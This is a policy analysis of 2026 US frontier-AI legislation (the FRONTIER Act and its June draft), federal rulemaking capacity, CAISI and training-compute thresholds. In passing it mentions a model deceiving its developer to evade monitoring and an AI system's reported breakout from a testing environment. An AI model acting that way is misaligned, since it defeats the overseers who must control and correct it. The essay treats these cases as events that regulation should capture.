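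Lawmakers can also get free drafting help from people outside the companies. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had published a complete model statute by October 2025. Its definition of "AI-related research and development expenditure" relied on standard accounting rules. The FRONTIER Act defines a very similar term, but counts spending regardless of how a company's accountants treat it. The sponsors may not have borrowed from Ball, but if they did, they also closed a loophole in his definition, and doing so would have taken some understanding.

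Campaign money fits the theory less well because its main purpose is to change who sits in Congress. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI regulation and is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 for the midterms. Meta put about $65 million into groups working on state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards. Brad Carson, who campaigned against preemption in the June draft, helps run it. A member of Congress who saw those sums might well avoid the subject of AI altogether out of fear, which Hall and Deardorff's model doesn't account for.

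### The June draft and the July bill

Two official texts from the U.S. House of Representatives allow a direct test of drafting skill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill that replaced its frontier AI provisions in July.

Both apply only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They differ on which of those companies owe what:

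| Duty | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Report safety incidents, and publish a report with each model release | Over $50 million in revenue | No minimum |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Hire a licensed verification organization | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |

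The June figures refer to the previous calendar year and the July figures to the previous 36 months.

The June draft set a revenue floor for all of its duties, so a company that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have had no duties under it. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. California's law also uses $500 million in revenue to decide which companies have the heavier duties, but it has no revenue floor for the basic ones. The draft's sponsors added that floor. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the aim was to spare startups and organizations with few resources. That treats low revenue as a sign of few resources, which is a bad assumption in this industry.

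The July changes only partly fix the problem. The heavier duties now depend on AI spending, but a company must still have revenue for them to apply. A company that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or register with the government. It would have to publish a report only when it released a model to outsiders. It would still have to report incidents, and the government could use the bill's new emergency powers to halt its work. These are improvements since June, but they leave out the routine checks that might catch a problem early.

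The draft gave companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the same deadline that a JD Supra summary gives for California's law. The FRONTIER Act cuts this to 72 hours, counted from when a company has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal finding.

The July bill also changes what counts as an incident. It adds deception, where a model misleads its developer to get around monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. But it drops the June draft's general category for failures of a model's safety measures. If a model's safeguards against weapons advice failed and nobody was hurt, the June draft would have required a report, but the July bill probably would not. These near misses are some of the most useful things a regulator could learn about.

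Neither text defines "loss of control", one of the events that companies must report. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin said an AI system's recent breakout from its developer's testing environment was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." A company might argue that such a breakout doesn't legally count as a loss of control because it regained control within minutes. Even if the company reported the incident, the public would see only anonymized totals in a yearly report, starting in 2028.

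A severability clause keeps the rest of a law in force when a court strikes down one part. The draft's table of contents lists no such clause, and the July bill has none. Companies could challenge the duty to publish safety information as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they handled content such as hate speech. If a court struck down the federal AI duties but kept the ban on state rules, nobody would be regulating the risks those duties covered.

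The sponsors need an inseverability clause, under which the ban ends if a court strikes down the federal duties. An ordinary severability clause would not help, because courts usually try to save the rest of a law anyway and the clause would encourage them to keep the ban. The need was greater in July than in June, because the June draft's ban would have expired after three years and the July version was permanent. Trahan's November revision removes most of the danger by sparing stronger state laws, which would still apply if a court struck down the federal rules.

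The draft's whistleblower section barred employers from punishing workers who reported violations of federal law involving AI. A worker who won a case could get the job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Bullock thought the section was too weak because it did not cover workers who reported a serious danger that broke no law. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix this, but the July bill had no whistleblower section.

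The bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident in confidence, so Americans for Responsible Innovation slightly overstated the problem when it objected that whistleblowers had no avenue for reporting violations of the new rules. An employee could use that channel, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing the employee afterwards. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the July ban on state rules covers developers' disclosures and reports, not retaliation against staff.

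The whistleblower section was most likely left out for procedural reasons. A release on Capitol Releases describes the FRONTIER Act as an update of the "Commerce-focused portions" of the draft. The whistleblower section would have sent complaints to the Labor Department, which falls under a different House committee. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went only to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Sending it to a third committee would have given one more chair the power to hold it up.

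### Slips in the text

Some mistakes had nothing to do with AI. The June draft gave auditors immunity from most lawsuits and took much of the wording from a law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs in health emergencies, so anyone suing an AI auditor would have had to describe misconduct relating to the "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim. The July bill dropped that passage. The June draft also required the auditor to judge a company's planned fixes within a week after an emergency audit report, but it didn't require the company to tell the auditor about them first. The July bill added that requirement.

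The revision introduced new errors. The FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to several of them by letter. The definition of a frontier developer, for example, depends on computing power set out in "subsection (l)", which does not exist. L is the twelfth letter, and the twelfth definition contains the compute threshold. The other letters match in the same way, so somebody evidently changed letters to numbers late in the drafting and forgot to update the cross-references. A judge would probably work this out, but a company's lawyers could use the mistake to delay a case.

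A more serious problem is that the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold, which would exempt more companies, but never lower it. The drafters imposed this limit even though they knew that algorithms were improving, and the same provision directs officials to take account of those improvements. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

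### Ignorance, bargaining and outside comment

The revenue-only trigger is the clearest mistake about the industry, and it came from a bill whose lead author, Obernolte, has a degree in AI. His technical knowledge did not help much, because the mistake was about how AI companies raise money. Leaving "loss of control" undefined also reflects a lack of knowledge, but specialists lack it too. The wrong letters and the vaccine language were careless copying errors that the chamber's lawyers would probably have caught with more time.

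Bargaining explains vague drafting better than a poor understanding of AI does. Bullock describes the June draft as a trade in which Obernolte accepted real oversight and Trahan accepted broad preemption. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase that, Bullock notes, no existing preemption law uses. Each side could read the phrase as it liked, and the courts would have had to settle its meaning later. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties." That may be right, but bipartisan drafting tends to produce vague language wherever the parties disagree.

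Other changes could be bargains or oversights. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry complaints about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", and the July bill reserved the most demanding audits for a few very large companies. The one-way threshold would also suit developers, but neither text shows who requested which changes.

Outside comments worked well where the sponsors had to give up little to make a correction. In response, the sponsors narrowed preemption to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft but endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had concerns about the draft but called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, while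 still asking for improvements, according to another release on Capitol Releases. Comments had less effect on auditors' recommendations. Bullock had warned that a company could hire an auditor and then ignore the advice. The July bill requires the company to describe its response and the auditor to judge whether that response is adequate, but it does not expressly require the company to carry out the recommendations. Comments also failed to keep the whistleblower section in the bill.

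These were good conditions for catching errors, because the sponsors had seven weeks to revise the draft and dozens of specialists read it for free. Leaders may have to negotiate an AI safety law privately as part of a defense bill, and the same mistakes could then become law before anyone outside the negotiations had seen them.

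## Can federal agencies turn a law into working rules?

Even a carefully drafted AI safety law would leave many details to an agency, probably the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a company reporting an incident to give the date, explain why the incident counts and say whether it involved internal use of the model, but regulations would have to settle what else the report should contain. Federal agencies issue thousands of rules a year, so they can turn laws into regulations. But they may not be able to do it fast enough for AI, and the office likely to get the job may not have the people and money for it.

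### From statute to enforcement

Rulemaking starts when Congress passes a statute that tells an agency to write rules on some subject. The agency's staff study the problem, talk to the companies and draft the rule. If the rule is significant, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews the draft, usually for up to 90 days. The agency then publishes it as a proposal.

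Anyone can comment, often for 30 to 60 days, and the agency has to answer the comments that matter. The White House office reviews the revised text, and the agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its reasons. Congress can still cancel the rule by joint resolution, as it did with a workplace ergonomics rule in 2001. Companies can also sue, and a court can strike down a rule it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious", which roughly means the agency didn't think it through or didn't explain it.

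If the rule survives, the agency needs staff who can inspect companies, demand documents and impose penalties. To change the rule later, the agency generally has to repeat the whole procedure.

The Commerce Department has tried to write rules for frontier AI. In October 2023, Biden ordered it to collect reports from developers, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not issued a final rule when Trump canceled the order four months later, and the proposal went no further.

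Some rules, including export controls, can skip the comment stage. In January 2025 the department issued a long and detailed rule on exports of AI chips and models without proposing it first. In May, under a new administration and two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it was dropping the rule. Skipping the comment stage saved time, but it also made the rule just as easy to abandon.

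### How long rulemaking takes

The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) is the usual source for the claim that rulemaking takes many years. It covers the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 93 months on average, or seven years and nine months, and ranged from 15 months to about 19 years. On average, 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal for public comment.

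Officials and outside experts blamed the delays on extra procedures, changing priorities and strict review by judges. Deadlines seemed to help. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the standards, and those took about 55 months. But for at least three of the nine, Congress had also let OSHA skip some of the usual steps, so the faster pace can't be credited to the deadlines alone.

OSHA can issue an emergency standard without waiting for comments, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983, because it found the required evidence too hard to gather. It tried again during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its rule requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested. OSHA has also been slow to revise its rules. They draw on about 200 industry standards, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA first adopted them,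 mostly in the early 1970s.

OSHA is an unusually slow agency. Senators at a hearing on the findings heard that OSHA took 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. OSHA also covers more than eight million workplaces, whereas a frontier AI regulator would deal with a handful of companies.

A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks is a closer match. It requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours, the same deadline that the FRONTIER Act sets for AI incidents. Congress gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency two years to propose detailed rules and 18 more months to finish them. The agency published its proposal in April 2024, only slightly late, but missed the deadline for the final rule. In June 2026, four years after the law passed, *Democratic Governance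 of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) noted that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

The cyber agency had more than 3,000 employees when it made its proposal, and it knew hacking well. But companies had no duty to report until the final rule took effect, so the delay postponed the whole scheme. In an AI law, Congress could avoid this by making the basic duty binding from a fixed date, even if the agency hasn't finished the details.

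### Has procedure made rulemaking too slow?

Many legal scholars think rulemaking has "ossified". The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that courts, presidents and Congress had kept adding requirements to the rulemaking process since the 1970s, until agencies took far too long to write important rules or avoided writing them. If this is right, an AI regulator would be slow no matter how good its staff were.

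Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked the claim against the roughly 2,700 rules that the Interior Department proposed and issued from 1950 to 1990. Up to 1975, the department finished about 90 per cent of its rules within a year of proposing them. After that, it finished about 65 per cent within a year and 90 per cent within two years.

Rulemaking did slow down, but Yackee and Yackee doubt that it became too slow. McGarity had considered one to two years normal for an earlier period and five years a sign of trouble. Only 17 of the Interior rules took five years or more. The department also issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period and completed almost the same share of its proposals. It probably spent part of the extra time writing better explanations. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014,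 partly because the agency now had to answer the public's comments.

Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and also found little support for the thesis. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites older research on 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

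Richard Pierce, a law professor who has long believed in ossification, replied that Interior Department rules were the wrong ones to test. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), he says ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred a year that the White House calls economically significant. Most Interior rules don't fit that description.

Pierce also objects that the study measured time only from the proposal. Courts expect a proposal to foreshadow the final rule and to identify the evidence behind it, so agencies do most of the work before they publish anything. He cites a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 90 EPA air pollution rules, which took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it.

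Pierce then applies the EPA ratio to the Interior rules and suggests that most of them really took six to eight years. That goes too far, since he has just said that routine rules are quick and most of the Interior rules were routine. He also admits that nobody has systematically measured how long the economically significant rules take.

An AI safety rule would probably be one of Pierce's difficult cases, because the evidence is new and the companies can afford to challenge every weak point in court. But agencies can write rules faster when Congress gives them a new task and watches them closely. After an explosion killed 78 coal miners in 1968, Congress passed a mine safety law, and the Bureau of Mines went from proposing three or four rules a year to 21 in 1971.

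The slow procedure also has some value for regulating AI. Khan points out that whichever company knows the most can influence a body that keeps revising its own standards, and that public consultation protects against this.

### Judges and the president gain power

Until 2024, judges had to accept any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute by the agency in charge of it. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it by 6 votes to 3 in *Loper Bright*, a dispute over whether a fisheries agency could make fishing boats pay for observers on board. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) explains that courts must now judge for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority.

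This makes vague drafting riskier. The FRONTIER Act, for example, doesn't define "loss of control." If a company disputed the Commerce Department's definition in court, the old doctrine would have required the judge to accept that definition if it was reasonable, but now the judge would decide what the term means.

Congress can still let an agency fill in details, but according to Tech Policy Press' *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, it has to be clear about which decisions it is handing over. One sentence telling the department to define "loss of control" would solve much of the problem. Similarly, CAISI might have tried to use the June draft's general rulemaking power to make companies act on an auditor's findings, but Bullock thought the statute should say so directly, given how sceptical courts have become.

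The practical effect may be small where Congress writes clearly, because judges can still give weight to an agency's expertise. It will be larger where bargaining has left the statute vague.

The other ruling concerns the president's power over regulators. For 90 years, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could remove only for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will.

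On the same day, the court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. But Congress can't use that exception to protect an AI regulator, because the ruling forbids giving the Federal Reserve new powers that have little to do with monetary policy, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

*Slaughter* changes little for the FRONTIER Act, because an office inside the Commerce Department would have answered to the president anyway. It matters more for proposals such as Mark Warner's AI Safety Board, whose members the president could probably fire. Congress could still require a quorum, or votes from both parties, before a board acted. The Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements might make it hard for an agency to act quickly, or at all.

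Presidential control can improve safety. A president who became alarmed about AI could redirect the regulator within days, and voters would know whom to blame if the regulator failed. But a company that wanted weaker rules would need to persuade only the president, as technology executives did when Trump shelved the first draft of his June order.

### CAISI and the Commerce Department

CAISI is the government's main hub for understanding advanced AI, according to IFP, a think tank that wants it to have more funding. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards but does not regulate. CAISI tests companies' models by agreement and has no power to require testing.

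Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the year, and $10 million of that went to CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more. IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, which is still only about five times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Jay Obernolte at a January hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

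Low pay is another problem because it makes hiring harder. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal salaries stop at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry pays even average AI specialists. But pay probably doesn't explain all of CAISI's trouble. Its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, has hired more than 100 technical staff, though it has advertised technical jobs at no more than about £145,000, which is less than the American ceiling.

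CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. In November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in about three years.

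CAISI has also stopped publishing its test results. In June, Republican Senator Budd asked two White House officials, Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, about reports that someone had ordered it to stop (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run CAISI around April, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which also described a plan to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House.

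Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both may be right, but outsiders are unlikely to spot political interference while CAISI publishes nothing.

Other parts of the government have taken on some of the work. The June order assigned the National Security Agency to test cyber capabilities. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the White House's AI portfolio and gave a task force under him 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Intelligence agencies know far more about hacking than the Commerce Department does, but they are not used to writing public rules for companies.

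No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration could close it without asking Congress. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, also existed only by executive order. Its 2024 report on a breach at Microsoft was widely praised, but in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

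### The FRONTIER Act's new office

The June draft would have taken CAISI out of NIST, put it into law and authorized $100 million a year for it. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate bill. The July bill didn't go that far. It created an under secretary of commerce for AI security but appropriated nothing for the office.

The commerce secretary would choose the under secretary, who would not need Senate confirmation or have a fixed term. Bullock doubted that the department would make AI safety a priority under Lutnick, who has generally signaled scepticism about it, but still saw value in having the law ready for a secretary who cared more. The case for building federal capacity early rests partly on the hope that such a secretary will take office.

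The office would also have lacked the power to subpoena documents or witnesses to check whether the incident reports it received were complete. Until regulations required more, a company could have met the bill's basic requirements by reporting a model's escape in three sentences.

The bill's emergency power was much stronger. If the commerce secretary found in writing that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for 45 days, and then for 90 more. Each violation could cost $10 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. None of this would need a new rule, so the secretary could act quickly enough to respond to an incident.

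But the secretary would first need to know about the danger. The bill required only the licensed private auditors of about five very large companies to refer such risks to the secretary. For everyone else, the warning would depend on an unfunded office noticing the risk in the reports it received.

Trahan's November revision reduces the harm that a weak office could do. Khan had warned that under a similar plan from OpenAI, Congress could override state laws immediately, while the federal system replacing them might take years to build. Under the revision, stronger state rules would still apply while the Commerce Department hired people and wrote regulations.

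OpenAI's plan shows another way that a lack of staff can weaken a rule. The plan would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but a company could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. As Khan points out, the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new model.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, and it publishes detailed test results, often soon after a model comes out. Like CAISI, it has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. The institute shows that a government can hire people who understand frontier models, but it has never had to write a binding rule and defend it in court.

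The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to a regulator. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom didn't work on safety. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and parts of it have since run late. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date was August 2, 2027. The act mostly sets out what these systems must achieve and relies on European standards bodies to work out how.

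The Commission had asked for those standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the duties until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also blamed late official guidance and governments that had been slow to name their enforcement authorities. The heads of more than 40 European companies had added political pressure in July 2025 by asking for a two-year pause. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on fixed dates instead. They delayed the duties by 16 months for most high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027, and by 12 months for products, to August 2, 2028.

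The act's duties for general-purpose models started on time, in August 2025, so these delays don't prove that governments can't regulate frontier AI. Independent experts had drafted a code of practice to explain the duties, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They finished ten weeks late, but three weeks before the duties began. They could work faster than the standards bodies partly because the code let companies use and describe their own methods for much of the work. The high-risk rules needed detailed standards for many kinds of product, and the standards bodies had to agree on them.

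### A rulemaking schedule beside the 2026 cyber tests

Suppose Congress passed an AI safety law on June 30, 2027, and the Commerce Department started writing the main regulation at once. If it took a year to publish a proposal and another year to finish, the final rule would arrive in June 2029. That would be a good pace, since it allows only slightly longer for the proposal than the department needed in 2024 and assumes the final stage goes as well as it did for about two thirds of the later Interior rules. The other rows use the same starting date but the pace of slower examples.

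| Pace | Proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| One year for each stage | June 2028 | June 2029 |
| Cyber incident reporting law | July 2029 | After September 2031 |
| EPA air pollution rules | June 2031 | December 2032 |
| Average OSHA standard | December 2031 | March 2035 |

The last row is too pessimistic for AI, especially if Congress set a deadline. The second row is the most worrying because that law had deadlines, an experienced agency and a fairly narrow subject. A lawsuit could delay any of these dates by a year or more if a court suspended the rule while it heard the case.

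AI capabilities changed much faster than this in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. On December 1, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest test network in every completed run. This test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never beaten it.

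If Congress had passed a law on the day of the April result, an agency on the fastest schedule would have been drafting its proposal on December 1, with more than four months to go. Its staff could have added the new result to the draft. Changes become harder after the proposal is published, because a court may reject a final rule that the proposal did not give notice of. A rule that came out in June 2029 would therefore rest largely on what officials knew about AI in June 2028.

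## Can safety be written as a legal requirement while the science is unsettled?

Even if an agency could write rules as fast as AI changes, it would still need to know what to require. Nobody has found a reliable way to show that a very capable model won't cause a catastrophe, so a law can't just require companies to pass an accepted test. Legislators can instead base rules on something measurable that roughly tracks the danger, such as the amount of computation used in training, or they can require something general, such as "reasonable care", and let someone else decide later what it means.

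### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a precise provision a rule and a general one a standard. A speed limit of 75 miles an hour is a rule. Montana switched to a standard in December 1995, requiring only that daytime drivers go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. An officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85, but gave no opinion in court on what speed would have been legal. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck down the standard as too vague, and Montana returned to a numerical limit the next year.

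In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow set out the trade-off between the two. A rule takes a lot of work to write, because lawmakers have to work out in advance which conduct is dangerous. After that it is easy to apply. An officer can enforce a speed limit with a radar gun, and drivers can check their own speed. A legislature can write a standard quickly, but then every company has to guess what a court will accept, and the judge has to learn the subject after the event. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the extra work when the same situation comes up very often.

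Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which favors standards over rules on Kaplow's reasoning. But courts usually work out what a standard means after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the first harm is a catastrophe.

Judges also need some precaution to compare the company's conduct with. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The owners said that few tugs carried radios, but a federal appeals court held them liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The court could reach that conclusion because everyone understood that a radio would have let the crews hear the weather forecast. A judge in a case about loss of control over an AI system would have no such obvious precaution to cite.

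AI safety laws tend to combine a precise rule for who is covered with looser duties for what they must do. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm, but only for models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

### Where 10^26 came from

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip many developers used at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, 10,000 of those chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations.

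Biden's 2023 order gave no reason for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. The most likely reason is that this exempted every existing model but would cover the next generation. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which is about half the threshold. The threshold was a guess about where serious danger might start, and the order required the Commerce Department to keep it up to date. For models trained mainly on biological data, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower.

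Other lawmakers then copied the number, or chose one ten times lower:

| Law or bill | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Canceled in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department export rule on chips and models | 10^26 | Dropped in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Before Congress |
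| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Circulating in Congress |

The European threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses large-scale risk. A company can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. This makes a badly chosen number less harmful, provided the Commission has people who can judge the exceptions.

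Heim and Koessler give good reasons for basing a regulatory threshold on training compute. A company can estimate its compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning the company's secrets. Because compute costs money, small developers mostly escape the burden. Using less compute to stay under the threshold normally makes the model worse. But they recommend the threshold only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look from the government. Other evidence should then determine what precautions a company has to take. They expect better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and danger, though perhaps gradually.

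### Frontier models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published figures that undermine the threshold. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification cited in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year since Gemini Ultra, as past trends suggested, they would have reached about 3 × 10^27 operations by 2026.

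By early March 2025, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But future models would be much bigger, according to Mollick's account, which Willison (2025) quoted on a programming blog. When California adopted 10^26 FLOP as its threshold that September, legislators could reasonably have expected the leading models to exceed it soon.

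A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, do exceed the threshold. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under California's law, so Anthropic probably is one. But the law requires release reports only for frontier models, so a company can release a very capable model below the threshold without one.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the proposal easier to trust.

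Kaplan's prediction is a bigger problem for the threshold than the disclosure is. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. A company could then lead the world in AI without ever counting as a frontier developer under American law.

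### How fast a threshold goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several lower estimates, including a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate based on open models.

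| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |

The last column also shows that Congress would gain between one and a little over two years by choosing 10^25 over 10^26. If Congress fixed a number in June 2027, the Commerce Department finished its main regulation in June 2029, and the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, that capability would take one thirty-sixth of the compute by the time the regulation was finished.

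These figures depend on some big assumptions. Sixfold is an average across many benchmarks, and progress on a particular dangerous skill, such as writing malware, could be much faster or slower. The rate may also change, since AI now does a growing share of the research. The calculation also assumes that every developer can use the improvements, but the leading companies keep many of theirs secret, so a less skilled rival might still need close to the original 10^26. Grok 4 illustrates how much skill matters. Its developer trained it on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

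The calculation also leaves out compute used outside the final training run. Developers use a lot of compute on experiments and on producing artificial training data. A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, but the small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. A company can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem.

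The arithmetic alone also does not show that frontier models will fall below the compute threshold. If developers increase their compute quickly enough, their best models will stay above it, and models below it will match only what earlier models could do. Kaplan's disclosure matters because it shows that some of the best models were below the threshold too.

Thresholds can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 in April 2025. They forecast 103 to 306 above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. The forecast gives that objection some support. A regulator could have to review hundreds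 of unremarkable models and still miss one of the most dangerous.

Kumar and Manning suggested a moving threshold that would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But it would require developers to disclose figures they usually keep secret, and it would worsen the problem of efficient developers falling below the threshold. If one company trained a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26, putting most of Anthropic's models even further below it.

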